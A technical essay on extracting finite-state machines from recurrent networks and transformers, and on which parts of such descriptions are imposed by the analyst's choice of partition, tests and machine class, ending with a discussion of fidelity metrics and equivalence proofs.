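# Observer-Imposed Structure in Discrete Descriptions of Neural Networks

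## States, partitions and what it means to extract a machine

A neural network computes by repeatedly multiplying continuous activations by weights and passing the results through simple functions. People who study trained networks mostly describe them with discrete objects, such as the states of a machine, if-then rules, "features" that are present or absent, and "circuits" that do one job. To derive these objects from the activations, an analyst has to decide which differences between activations count. A part of the description is *observer-imposed* if it comes from that decision and not from the network, so that another analyst who made an equally defensible choice would have found something else in the same weights.

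Researchers have been extracting finite-state machines from recurrent networks since around 1990. This is the oldest setting for the problem and the one where it is easiest to state exactly, and its vocabulary carries over to newer methods.

### Networks and machines

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a vector of activations, the hidden state h, from each step to the next. Given the symbol a, it computes a new hidden state, h' = f(h, a), and a second function turns the hidden state into an output. These two functions contain all the trained weights and stay the same at every step. *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Jacobsson, 2006) compares the definitions of a recurrent network and a finite-state machine, which match almost item for item. Both have inputs, outputs, states, a transition function, an output function and a starting state. The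 difference is that the network's states are vectors of real numbers, while the machine has a finite number of states.

A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, has no such loop over time. It holds one vector for each position in the text and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from other positions into each vector. "Hidden state" here means the vector that goes from one layer to the next. No fixed map carries a summary of the past forward, so the comparison with a machine is less direct, as van Rossem and Saxe (2025) point out in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*.

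A finite automaton has finitely many states, one of which is the start state. A transition rule d gives the next state for each current state and input symbol, and each state is labeled accept or reject. Van Rossem and Saxe use a standard example, the parity machine, which determines whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. It needs only two states, Even and Odd, for strings of any length. It starts in Even, switches states on every 1, and stays where it is on every 0. It accepts the string if it ends in Odd.

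### Equivalent histories

A parity machine with five states can give all the same answers as one with two, but two is the number of equivalence classes of input histories. Two histories are equivalent if every possible continuation gets the same outputs after one as after the other. For parity, 1 and 100 are equivalent because both contain an odd number of 1s, so the answers agree whatever comes next. The histories 1 and 11 are not equivalent because they get different answers even before any further input.

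If two histories are not equivalent, some continuation gets different answers after them, so a correct machine cannot be in the same state after both. It therefore needs at least one state for each class of equivalent histories. One per class is also enough, because equivalent histories stay equivalent when the same symbol follows both, so the classes can serve as the states, with a well-defined rule for moving between them. This machine is the minimal automaton, and it is unique except for the names of its states. A finite automaton for a set of strings exists exactly when the number of classes is finite. This is the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which Marzouk (2020) sets out in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*. The number of classes is infinite for the set of strings that consist of some number of a's followed by equally many b's. Three a's and four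 a's are not equivalent, since adding three b's gives a string in the set only after three a's, and the same reasoning applies to any two different numbers of a's.

This definition does not refer to hidden states or how to group them. If we apply it to a trained network's own outputs, including its mistakes, the resulting classes are a fact about how the network behaves. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) based tests of transformers on the theorem, which lets one compare histories without deciding what the activations mean.

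The definition covers every continuation, and nobody can test them all. It also depends on what counts as an output. A network that produces probabilities will have many equivalent histories if the analyst looks only at the most likely output, and perhaps hardly any if the exact probabilities have to match. Shalizi and Moore's *What Is a Macrostate?* uses the strict probabilistic version, in which two histories are equivalent if they give the same probability distribution over futures.

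### When a partition yields a machine

Most extraction algorithms start with the network's hidden states. A partition divides the space of hidden states into cells, and p(h) is the cell that contains the hidden state h. Jacobsson borrows terms from physics and calls the hidden state vectors microstates and the cells macrostates. Each cell contains uncountably many vectors. The cells are the states of a true machine only if two conditions hold.

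1. The network's output is the same everywhere in a cell.
2. p(f(h, a)) = d(p(h), a) for every symbol a and every reachable h, meaning every hidden state that some input string leads to.

The second condition is closure. On the left, the network takes its step and the analyst then looks up the cell. On the right, the analyst looks up the cell first and the machine then takes its step. If the two results always agree, the current cell and the next symbol determine the next cell, regardless of where in the current cell the network is. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) states the same requirement for physical systems in general, and notes that agreement over one step implies agreement over any finite number of steps. A machine that starts in the right cell will therefore be in the same cell as the network after every step.

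When the steps are random, the corresponding property is strong lumpability, which requires every point in a cell to have the same total probability of jumping into any given other cell. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) presents a theorem of Kemeny and Snell that this condition is necessary and sufficient for the present cell to carry all the information in the past cells about the next one, however the system starts.

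Closure can hold in continuous hardware, and ordinary computers depend on it. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the command c = a + b. The new value of c depends on the values of a and b, not on the spins of the electrons in the transistors.

If both conditions hold, any two histories that end in the same cell lead to the same outputs on any further input, so they are equivalent. The partition may still be finer than necessary, with equivalent histories in different cells. Marzouk warns that an overly coarse partition tends to put non-equivalent histories into one state.

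An invented network small enough to check by hand shows how closure fails. Its hidden state is a single number, h, which starts at 0.2. Let s be +1 if h is positive and −1 if h is negative. An input of 0 changes h to (h + s)/2, and an input of 1 changes it to −(h + s)/2. The network outputs "even" when h is positive and "odd" when h is negative.

| Hidden state | After a 0 | After a 1 |
|---|---|---|
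| 0.2 (start) | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| −0.6 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| −0.8 | −0.9 | 0.9 |

The values approach 1 and −1 without reaching either, so in exact arithmetic the network never visits the same hidden state twice. A single boundary at zero still gives a perfect parity machine. An input of 0 always keeps the sign and an input of 1 always flips it, so both conditions hold.

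Adding a boundary at 0.7 gives three cells: Odd (below zero), Low (zero to 0.7) and High (above 0.7). Outputs are still constant on each cell, but closure fails. Low contains both 0.2 and 0.6. On input 0, the point 0.2 moves to 0.6 and stays in Low, while 0.6 moves to 0.8 and lands in High. An analyst who sees only the cells would see the same state and symbol lead to two different cells, and might mistake the effect of a badly placed boundary for randomness in the network. Closure would have held if the extra boundary had been at 0.5.

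One repair is refinement, splitting cells until closure holds again. Adding a boundary at 0.5 to the existing one at 0.7 puts 0.2 and 0.6 in separate cells. All the transitions are then consistent, and the result is a correct parity machine with four states, three of which output "even". Standard automaton minimization merges those three, leaving Even and Odd. Similarly, Van Rossem and Saxe extracted a machine with far more than two states from a 100-unit recurrent network trained on parity, and minimization reduced it to the two-state one.

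### Where the analyst comes in

An extracted machine depends most obviously on the partition. Kolen and Pollack (1993), in *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems*, remark that a rock never changes state at one level of description and passes through a great many states at the atomic level, so a count of states means little until someone fixes the level. Many methods group hidden states by closeness, but that does not settle the level. Kolen, in *Fool's Gold*, objects that two states are the same only if all their future outputs agree, which is a different property from nearness in activation space. The translation from system to symbols can even be a machine itself. Cavaliere and Leupold (2009), in *Complexity through the Observation of Simple Systems*, survey a model of computing in which an observer records the behaviour of a simple system. With the right observer, one fixed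 system can yield any computation, which makes it hard to credit the result to the system.

But the observer has less freedom over the partition than this suggests. On Shalizi and Moore's account, which seems right, the observer picks the first partition by choosing what to measure. If its cells do not predict their own future, the observer has to refine it, and there is exactly one coarsest refinement that does. The dynamics determine where this process ends. In the toy network, an observer who starts with a boundary at zero can stop at once with two states, while one who also insists on the boundary at 0.7 needs four.

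A description also depends on the inputs the analyst tries. If every test string given to the toy network begins with a 1, the hidden state 0.6 never occurs, the only point in Low is the starting one, and the bad boundary at 0.7 looks closed. Van Rossem and Saxe's extraction method makes both kinds of choice explicit, since it takes a chosen set of input strings and treats two hidden states as one if they lie within a chosen small distance. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) addresses the sampling problem by searching for counterexamples, which are valid sequences on which a model predicts an invalid continuation. One counterexample proves that the model is unsound, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that it is sound, because a better search might have succeeded.

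The choice of tests can change which machine is correct. Nixon (2026), in *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction*, studies environments whose true state is hidden, and merges two histories when no controller from a fixed family can tell them apart. Each family has a unique smallest machine. Shrinking the family either leaves the machine the same or makes it coarser. So once the family of tests is fixed, there is a fact about which machine is correct, but it is relative to those tests.

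Third, the extracted machine depends on the class of machines the analyst allows. With the partition boundary at 0.7 and random strings of two or more symbols as input, a network in Low stays there on two-thirds of the 0s it receives and moves to High on the rest. If the analyst allows probabilistic machines, the extracted machine includes a one-third chance of moving to High, although nothing in the network is random. If the analyst allows only deterministic machines, a common remedy, which Marzouk describes, is to keep the more frequent transition, so the machine stays in Low on every 0. This machine's transitions sometimes differ from the network's, yet it answers every parity question correctly, so correct answers alone are weak evidence that a machine's states match the network's.

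The choice of machine class matters most when no machine in the class matches the network. Marzouk notes that even a network that generalizes well on a task a finite automaton can do may not behave like any finite automaton. An extraction algorithm that can only return finite automata will still return one, and in that case the result is finite because of the algorithm, not the network.

### Inexact is not the same as imposed

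It would be a mistake to call every flawed description imposed. A description is inexact if it gets some outputs or transitions wrong, and it can still approximate something that is there. Nixon gives a case where one can put a limit on the damage. Group histories whose futures differ by at most ε, under every controller in the family, and the total reward that the merged model predicts over T steps is off by at most L·T·ε, where L measures how strongly the reward depends on what the agent observes. The closer the grouping, the smaller the possible error. (The guarantee is only as good as L. In Tiger, a standard test problem with a heavy penalty for opening the door that hides a tiger, L is 110 and the bound is vacuous.)

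Omitting detail from a description does not show that the observer imposed its structure, either. Shalizi and Moore calculate that, for a cubic centimetre of argon at fixed temperature and pressure, 87% of the information in the internal energy bears on the energy a millisecond later. For the full state of all the molecules, the figure is about 50% over a nanosecond. The energy omits nearly all the molecular detail, but it predicts its own future more efficiently than the full state does.

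Shalizi and Moore's example of an imposed distinction is the nematic liquid crystal, whose rod-shaped molecules line up along a common axis but look the same turned end over end. An observer who did not know this might record the axis as an arrow with a head and a tail. The arrow's direction would be random, and merging the two directions would lose no predictive power. Measuring the arrow more carefully would not help, because the error is in the distinction itself.

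A description can also be exact and still partly imposed. The four-state parity machine makes no mistakes, and its extra states track something real, since the size of the toy network's hidden state grows with the number of symbols read so far. But finer cuts on both sides of zero give equally error-free machines with five, six or any larger number of states. The analyst chose the cuts that produce four states, and the two underlying classes of equivalent histories would exist whatever the cuts.

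## How automata are extracted from recurrent networks

The toy network has a single hidden unit, so anyone can check its partition by hand. Trained networks may have hundreds of units, so researchers use algorithms instead. The earliest studies, around 1990, only clustered the hidden states of networks that had learned small grammars. The clusters often matched the states of the grammar, but they did not show which state follows which. Jacobsson recounts that Jeffrey Elman, who introduced one of the standard recurrent architectures, complained of this limitation in 1990. Extraction algorithms also identify the transitions between states.

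In a 2005 review, Jacobsson found that most of these algorithms share the same four steps, each of which requires the analyst to make a decision.

| Step | What the algorithm does | What the analyst decides |
|---|---|---|
| Quantize | Divides the space of hidden states into cells | The shape and number of the cells |
| Generate states | Runs the network on inputs and notes the cells and outputs | Which inputs to use, and from which hidden states to run them |
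| Build transitions | Records which cell follows which on each symbol | What to do when the records conflict or have gaps |
| Minimize | Merges states whose future outputs agree | Whether to minimize at all, and how to treat the gaps |

For the first step alone, Jacobsson counted eight techniques in the literature and found no study that compared them.

### The grid method

C. Lee Giles, Christian Omlin and colleagues developed the first of these algorithms in the early 1990s, and it was still the most widely used when Jacobsson wrote. *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996) examines the quality of the rules the algorithm produces. The method works as follows for a network with N hidden units.

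1. Divide the range of each unit into q equal intervals. This cuts the space of hidden states into q^N box-shaped cells.
2. Take the network's starting hidden state. Its cell becomes the start state of the machine, labeled accept or reject according to the network's output at that point.
3. From that hidden state, feed the network each symbol of the alphabet in turn, and record the cell in which it lands as the transition for that symbol.
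4. If the cell is new, add it to the machine, label it by the network's output, and keep the hidden state that landed there. If the cell is already in the machine, throw the new hidden state away.
5. Repeat step 3 for every hidden state kept, oldest first, until none remain. This order of work is a breadth-first search.
6. Minimize the resulting automaton.

The usual advice is to start with q = 2 and raise q until the automaton classifies the whole training set correctly.

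The number of cells grows quickly with q and the number of hidden units. With 8 hidden units there are 256 cells at q = 2 and 6,561 at q = 3. With 1,000 units there are about 10^301 cells even at q = 2. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, point out that the original demonstrations used 8 hidden values, while later networks have hundreds or thousands. The search visits only a small share of the cells, so these totals overstate the computation needed. But raising q refines the whole grid, including cells that were already adequate.

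Step 4 matters most for interpreting the result. The first hidden state found in a cell stands for the whole cell, and the search never tries another state from that cell. The network's update is a function, so one hidden state and one symbol lead to exactly one new hidden state, which lies in exactly one cell. Each cell therefore gets exactly one transition per symbol. The search also ends, because there are finitely many cells. The extracted machine is therefore always finite and deterministic, whether or not closure holds and regardless of what the network has learned.

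The same search can be run with any partition, so the toy network can show what information is lost when closure fails, as it does for the cells Odd, Low and High. The search starts at 0.2, in Low. An input of 0 leads to 0.6, which is also in Low, so the algorithm records that Low stays in Low on a 0 and discards 0.6. It therefore does not record that another 0 would take the network to 0.8, in High. The omission is harmless here because Low and High both output "even", and the resulting three-state automaton is a correct parity machine.

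Now suppose the analyst draws only one boundary, at −0.7. From 0.2, the network moves to 0.6 on input 0 and to −0.6 on input 1. Both points lie in the starting cell, so the search ends. The extracted machine is deterministic, but it has only one state and labels every string "even", which is wrong for about half of all inputs.

So a definite answer from the grid method is no evidence that the network works like an automaton. The choice of q also affects which automaton is extracted, and Omlin and Giles report that their algorithm can extract different automata that are all consistent with the training data. Jacobsson describes one response, which was to extract at several values of q and check whether the minimized automata agreed. Omlin, Giles and Miller took agreement as a sign that the network would generalize well. Agreement is better evidence than any single extraction, because an automaton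 produced by an accident of one grid is unlikely to appear again with a different grid. The usual stopping rule provides weaker evidence because it compares the automaton with the correct answers instead of the network's answers, so it selects automata that do the task, whether or not the network does it the same way.

### Clusters and conflicting transitions

Clustering places the cells according to where the recorded hidden states lie. In k-means, the most common version, the analyst picks a number k, and the algorithm positions k centres close to the states. Each cell consists of the points nearest to one centre. A self-organizing map also fits centres to the states, but it links them in a fixed layout, so that moving one centre also moves its neighbours. With both methods, the number of cells no longer depends on the number of hidden units.

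In 1993, Zeng and colleagues combined k-means with breadth-first search. They ran the network from the centre of each cell instead of from the first point found there. By the argument above, this too guarantees a deterministic machine. But each centre is an average of several hidden states, and the network may never enter it.

In sampling, the analyst runs the network on ordinary strings instead of searching, and records every transition that occurs. This avoids testing the network on inputs it would never receive. It also exposes failures of closure, because the same cell and symbol can lead to two different cells in the records, as Low and 0 do in the toy network. Researchers have handled such conflicts in several ways.

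According to Jacobsson, Manolios and Fanelli (1994) restarted their clustering from new random centres until it produced a deterministic machine, which might never happen. When this procedure succeeds, the machine's determinism is partly a result of selection, because the analyst has discarded every partition that lacked it.

Watrous and Kuhn, in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, treat a conflict as a sign that the boundaries are in the wrong place. If one state and symbol lead to two different states, they move or remove boundaries until those two next states become one. Refinement instead splits the current state. If a state receives both accepted and rejected strings, Watrous and Kuhn split it too. In the toy network, merging the next states would remove the boundary at 0.7 and leave two states, while refinement leaves four. Both machines are correct,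 so the conflict alone does not determine which repair to use.

Unlike the grid search, this procedure can fail, and Watrous and Kuhn say that a network for which no partition works may have no finite-state interpretation. In practice they used a shortcut, counting two hidden states as the same if every unit agreed to within a threshold, which they adjusted for each network. The thresholds that gave correct automata ranged from 0.1 down to 0.00001. One of these automata correctly accepted strings containing only 1s, of any length, but the network it came from failed on a string of 100 ones because its hidden units began to oscillate after about the thirtieth symbol.

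Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*, keep only the more frequent transitions. How well this works depends on the task. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, tried k-means with 20 clusters and majority votes on the Tomita languages, seven sets of strings over two symbols that are the field's standard benchmark. The method recovered the correct automaton for six of them. For the seventh, strings with at most four alternating blocks of the two symbols, it produced a one-state automaton with 57% accuracy, although the network itself was always right.

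Samples also lack transitions for symbols that never occurred in a given state. Schellhammer and colleagues (1998) sent all these missing transitions to an extra "rescue state", which made the machine complete and let it produce a guess where it would otherwise have stopped. The rescue state corresponds to no cell, so it is clearly imposed by the observer.

Tiňo and Vojtek (1998) kept the conflicting transitions and turned their frequencies into probabilities. The resulting stochastic machine discards less information than a deterministic one. Its probabilities measure how often sampled states fall in different parts of a cell, so they are most useful for showing where the partition fails.

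### Correcting the partition

Jacobsson's algorithm, CrySSMEx (Crystallizing Substochastic Sequential Machine Extractor), uses recorded runs of a network to refine a partition of its state space towards closure. It begins with one cell that covers the whole space and builds a stochastic machine from the runs. If a machine state leaves the output uncertain, the algorithm finds the input symbol for which the output is most uncertain, collects the hidden states in which the network received that symbol, and groups them by the output that followed. It then splits the cell to separate the groups. Once a state's outputs are certain, it does the same for uncertain next states. After each round of splitting, it merges states that no recorded continuation distinguishes. It stops when every probability is 0 or 1.

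Jacobsson tested the extraction method on a network with two hidden units that predicted the next letter in a random sequence of the pieces "ba", "dii" and "guuu". After three rounds, the method produced a deterministic machine. Grid search on the same task produced many states that the network never visited on real sequences.

A harder test used strings of n a's followed by n b's, with n from 1 to 10. CrySSMEx extracted a machine with eleven states from each of 100 trained networks. A grid typically had to be at least 40 by 40 to reproduce a network's behaviour, and it then gave between 25 and 70 states. No finite automaton can handle this language for unlimited n. Eleven states are just enough to count from 0 to 10, so the number probably comes from the longest strings in the sample. The 100 machines fell into two types, 90 of one and 10 of the other, with identical outputs on the sampled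 strings. Jacobsson suspects that the networks had developed two different dynamics.

Jacobsson describes CrySSMEx as free of parameters, which is true in that nobody has to set q or k. The analyst still chooses the sample and decides which outputs count as different. The rule for merging states is a less obvious choice. Suppose states A and C give different outputs after some symbol, and state B never received that symbol. B is then compatible with both A and C in the records, but it cannot be equivalent to both. The first version of the algorithm merged two states only if they were compatible with exactly the same set of other states. A later version, which Jacobsson, Frank and Federici describe in *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, merges all three, even though A and C are known to differ. Under that rule, a single state with no recorded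 outgoing transitions could cause all the states to merge into one, because it is compatible with every other state.

They applied the later version to a word-prediction network with 1,000 recurrent units, far too many for a full grid, and the first round of splitting produced a machine with five states. The weights into and within the recurrent layer were random, and training had changed only the layers that received its output, so the algorithm was dividing a space that learning had not shaped.

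Weiss and colleagues go further and derive the states from behaviour alone. They build on Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm L*, which learns an automaton by asking a teacher two kinds of question. A membership query asks whether a given string belongs to the language. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if not, asks for a string that it classifies wrongly. L* keeps a growing set of test continuations and puts two histories in different states if adding the same test continuation to both gives different answers. Its states therefore approximate the classes of equivalent histories, based on finitely many tests.

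When a trained network serves as the teacher, membership queries are easy because the analyst can run the string through the network. Equivalence queries are probably intractable to answer exactly, so Weiss and colleagues approximate them with a partition of the network's state space that starts as a single cell. They build a machine from the partition by breadth-first search and compare it with the automaton that L* proposes. A conflict arises when two histories end in the same cell but in different states of the proposed automaton. For some continuation, the proposed automaton then accepts one of the extended strings and rejects the other, while the machine built from the partition classifies both the same way. The analyst resolves the conflict by running both extended strings through the network. If the network classifies either one differently from the proposed automaton, L* receives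 that string as a counterexample and revises the automaton. Otherwise the cell is too coarse, and a classifier splits it in two.

Cell boundaries are used only to help find counterexamples, so a bad one cannot add states to the final automaton. The paper describes every state in that automaton as "justified by concrete input to the network". This improves on methods in which a misplaced boundary can create states that survive minimization. The method also found strings misclassified by networks that had scored 100% on both training and test data, which showed that those networks had not learned the intended language.

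The main remaining decision is when to stop. For some networks the process runs for a long time and produces automata with more than 30,000 states, so Weiss and colleagues set a limit on time or size and return the latest proposal. If a network has infinitely many classes of equivalent histories, no proposal is final, and the limit determines how many states the returned automaton has. Even when the automaton and the partition agree completely, the network may differ from both.

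State merging needs no equivalence queries. Merrill and Tsilivis take a modest set of strings and build a prefix tree, an automaton with a separate state for every beginning of every string. Each state carries the network's accept-or-reject decision and its hidden state. The tree covers only these strings, so the algorithm generalizes it by merging two states if their decisions match and the cosine similarity of their hidden states, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, exceeds 1 − κ. Merging can leave a state with two transitions for one symbol, but a standard conversion restores determinism, so this method also guarantees a deterministic automaton. The last step minimizes the automaton. Alquézar and Sanfeliu had used a related approach in 1994, merging the closest pairs of states in a prefix tree until the next merger would cause a contradiction.

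The method still requires a choice of κ. For strings that repeat "ab" any number of times, κ = 0.5 merged too much and gave an automaton that accepted only the empty string. κ = 0.01 gave a correct but highly redundant automaton, which minimization reduced to the right two states. A smaller κ is therefore safer, as long as it still allows enough merging for the automaton to generalize. With 300 strings and κ = 0.01, the method recovered the correct automaton for the first six Tomita languages in every run and for the seventh in three of five runs.

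Merrill and Tsilivis also derive a condition under which κ is safe. Suppose the network has d hidden units and each hidden state, scaled to length 1, lies within a distance ε of a vector in which every unit is at one of two extremes. If √κ < √2·(1/√d − ε), any two states that pass the similarity test share the same extreme vector. For their 100-unit networks and ε = 0, κ must be below 0.02. The condition allows κ to be chosen from a measurable quantity rather than arbitrarily, but only for networks whose hidden states are already close to discrete.

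### Networks that play games

The methods described so far assume a small input alphabet, but a network that plays a video game receives images as input. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) therefore quantize the observations as well as the hidden states. They train a small network, called a quantized bottleneck, to compress each hidden state into a code whose entries are all −1, 0 or 1, and to rebuild the hidden state from that code. A second bottleneck does the same for features of the image. They insert both into the game-playing network, so that all information passes through the codes.

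This guarantees closure, because the modified network rebuilds its hidden state from the code alone, so the current code and the next observation code determine what it does next. However, a machine extracted from the modified network describes that network, which may play differently from the original. In Pong, the score fell only from 21 to 20 when the bottlenecks were added, and returned to 21 after further training to imitate the original. In Breakout, it fell from 773 to between 25 and 85, and further training raised it only to between 377 and 423, partly because the modified network never learned to press the fire button after clearing the first board.

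The size of the bottleneck also affects the extracted automaton. For the Tomita language of strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, Koul and colleagues tried two bottleneck sizes on the same network. With 16 units, they got 316 states, which minimization reduced to the correct 4. With 8 units, they got 192 states, which minimization reduced to 115, far more than the language requires.

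In Pong, minimization reduced about 380 states to 3 or 4 without changing the score. The three-state machine had one state for each action, and the observation alone determined the next state. Koul and colleagues concluded that the network reacted to the screen and did not need memory.

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, examined such machines before minimization and interpreted them very differently. They counted decision points, the states at which the next state depends on the observation. One of their Pong machines had 383 states and no decision points, so it ran through a fixed series of states. After minimization, it had three states, all of them decision points. A Boxing machine with 1,274 states and no decision points was reduced to 19 states, all of them decision points.

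Minimization is supposed to preserve behaviour, but it can probably introduce decisions by filling gaps in the transition table. A table for 383 states and 369 observations has about 141,000 entries, and a machine that follows a single path fills in very few of them. The minimization procedure, which Paull and Unger published in 1959, was designed for incomplete tables and can treat a blank entry as whatever permits the most merging. If nearly every frame appears at only one moment in the game, all the states that share an action can merge, and the frame can then determine what comes next. This can turn a machine that only tracks time into one that looks up its next step from the frame. The two machines agree on every recorded game but would behave differently if a frame appeared at the wrong time. The theorem that the minimal automaton is unique does not apply, because it assumes that every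 history has a defined answer.

Danesh and colleagues also tested whether the decision points that did exist served any purpose. They removed branches one at a time, made the machine take the most frequent remaining branch instead, and kept the change if the score did not drop. In another Pong machine, a decision point led into one of three loops depending on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between even and odd rounds. Removing all but one branch did not lower the score. In all seven Atari games they studied, they could remove every decision point without lowering the score, which left a fixed sequence of actions.

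That result shows that the observations were unnecessary, but not that the network ignored them. The games were deterministic, so a fixed sequence of actions that works once will always work. Before pruning, most of the machines did branch on what was on the screen. In Lunar Lander, a control task with random variation, pruning left 184 of 195 decision points in one machine and 230 of 249 in another. In randomized Atari games, Danesh and colleagues found that different episodes passed through largely separate sets of states. They could not tell whether their quantization was inadequate or the network really did store many separate action patterns.

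### Transformers

Most of these methods need to restart a network from a hidden state and feed it one more symbol, or at least to assume that the hidden state determines what happens next. In a transformer, the next output depends on stored vectors for all the earlier positions, and the number of these vectors grows with the text. A partition of the vectors at one position cannot be expected to satisfy closure, because two texts can produce similar vectors there but different stored vectors at earlier positions.

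Membership queries carry over to transformers unchanged, since they use only the model's answers. The equivalence check of Weiss and colleagues does not carry over, because it explores a partition of hidden states step by step. Random strings could replace it, though Weiss and colleagues warn that random sampling may be slow to find a counterexample when the automaton and the network are already similar. State merging formally requires only a vector and a decision for each prefix, and a transformer trained to classify prefixes can supply both. But the analyst must choose a layer as well as a threshold, and similarity between two vectors is weaker evidence that two prefixes are equivalent than it is in a recurrent network. The transformer tests of 2024 and 2026 described earlier avoid these difficulties because they do not divide the activation space into states.

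## What fidelity measures and what it leaves open

One network can yield several different automata, depending on the method and its settings, so researchers need criteria for judging them. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle proposed a widely used set in 1995. Jacobsson lists the four qualities of extracted rules that it covers:

- **Accuracy** is how well the rules handle unseen examples of the task.
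- **Fidelity** is how well the rules reproduce the network's behaviour, errors included.
- **Consistency** is the extent to which different networks trained on the same task yield equivalent rules.
- **Comprehensibility** is how readable the rules are, or simply how few of them there are.

When Jacobsson reviewed the field, he found no study that had tested fidelity separately from accuracy. Researchers had mostly worked with networks that performed well, and for such networks the two scores are almost the same.

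### When the machine outperforms the network

In their paper on verification, Wang and colleagues define accuracy as the share of test strings that a machine or a network labels correctly, and fidelity as the share that the machine and the network label the same way. When there are only two labels, a network with accuracy a and a machine with accuracy b must have a fidelity between |a + b − 1| and 1 − |a − b|. A machine with 100% accuracy extracted from a network with 90% accuracy therefore has a fidelity of 90%. If both have 90% accuracy, their fidelity can range from 80%, when they never err on the same string, to 100%, when they err on the same strings.

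Extracted machines sometimes do much better than their networks. An earlier paper from the same group, *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017), contains an extreme case. On the language of strings made up only of 1s, a network with a perfect training score reached about 0.004 on the test set, while the automaton extracted from it scored 1.0. For repetitions of "10", the two test scores were 0.02 and 1.0. (The table labels these figures as errors, but they rise with training, so 1.0 must be the best score.)

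This result is good for someone who wants to learn the grammar. A network's hidden state can drift on long strings until the output changes, as in Watrous and Kuhn's network that failed on a string of 100 ones. An automaton's states cannot drift, so extraction can remove such errors. But the result is bad for someone who wants to explain the network, because the automaton leaves out the errors that an explanation should account for. An engineer who checked the automaton instead of the network would find no fault, and the network would go on mislabeling strings. Jacobsson therefore recommends accuracy as the criterion for modelling a domain and fidelity for analysing a network.

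### High fidelity from a machine that rejects everything

Fidelity depends heavily on the choice of test strings. Tomita's fourth language consists of the binary strings that do not contain 000. Suppose we compare a network that has learned this language perfectly with two wrong machines. One has a single state and rejects every string. The other has nearly the right rule but forbids 0000 instead of 000.

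| Test strings | Agreement of the machine that rejects everything | Agreement of the machine that forbids 0000 |
|---|---|---|
| All strings of length 10 | 50.8% | 73.7% |
| All strings of length 20 | 78.7% | 69.1% |
| All strings of length 50 | 98.3% | 84.5% |
| Length 20, half accepted and half rejected | 50.0% | 80.4% |

Of the 1,048,576 strings of length 20, the language contains 223,317, so the one-state machine agrees with the network on the other 78.7%. At length 50 it agrees on about 98%, because a long random string almost always contains 000. At both lengths it scores higher than the machine with the nearly correct rule, even though its output does not depend on the input.

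Most of the benchmark languages have this problem. *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) classifies the Tomita languages by how quickly the number of accepted strings grows with length. In five of the seven, it grows more slowly than the total number of strings, so the share of accepted strings approaches zero and a machine that rejects everything approaches perfect agreement. The exceptions are the two languages defined by counting 0s and 1s.

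Balancing the test set ranks the two machines correctly, but the rejected strings may still be too easy. A random string of length 50 contains 000 at six positions on average, so a machine can miss several of them and still reject the string. Strings in which 000 occurs only once are a harder test. A fidelity score therefore means little without the lengths and class balance of the test strings and the score of a machine that always gives the same answer. The same caution applies to reconstruction scores for sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of learned vectors, and to faithfulness scores for circuits.

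### Proofs and samples

No test set contains every string, so ideally one would prove that the machine and the network always agree. In *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) show that no algorithm can decide, for every weighted finite automaton and every network in one broad class, whether the two assign the same number, or weight, to every string. The networks in this class are language models with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. The proof builds on Siegelmann and Sontag's result that a recurrent network can simulate any computer program by storing the program's memory in the digits of its activations. An algorithm that decided equivalence would therefore answer questions about arbitrary programs that no algorithm can answer.

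The comparison is EXP-hard even when restricted to a finite set of strings, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it.

Approximation is more feasible if the weights form a probability distribution over strings, because an algorithm can then estimate the largest difference between the two models' probabilities for any string. One way is to list strings until they account for nearly all of each model's probability, since the models cannot differ on any unlisted string by more than the probability that remains. But the list may be very long, and Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that the approximation is NP-hard even over a finite set of strings, so an efficient algorithm probably does not exist.

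These results concern general algorithms, and particular networks can still be easy to verify, such as the toy parity network, which one can check by hand. The undecidability result also assumes unlimited precision. A real computer stores each activation in a fixed number of bits, so a network with 100 units of 32 bits each has at most 2^3200 hidden states and is a finite automaton. Equivalence is then decidable in principle, but checking that many states is infeasible, and Marzouk and de la Higuera note that their NP-hardness argument extends to finite precision.

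The practical alternative is to test random strings. If a machine disagrees with the network on more than a fraction ε of strings drawn from some distribution, the chance of finding no disagreement in m independent draws is at most (1 − ε)^m. With 300 draws, a machine whose fidelity is below 99% has less than a 5% chance of passing. Computer scientists call this guarantee "probably approximately correct", where "probably" refers to the 5% and "approximately" to the 1%. An algorithm like L*, which proposes one automaton after another, needs larger samples in later rounds to keep the total risk of accepting such a machine below 5%.

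The guarantee holds only for the distribution from which the test strings were drawn. On random strings of length 100, a machine that rejects everything disagrees with a perfect network for Tomita's fourth language on about one string in 3,800. It would pass the 300-string test about 92% of the time, and the test's conclusion would be true, since the machine's fidelity on that distribution is above 99.9%.

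### What comparisons of methods have scored

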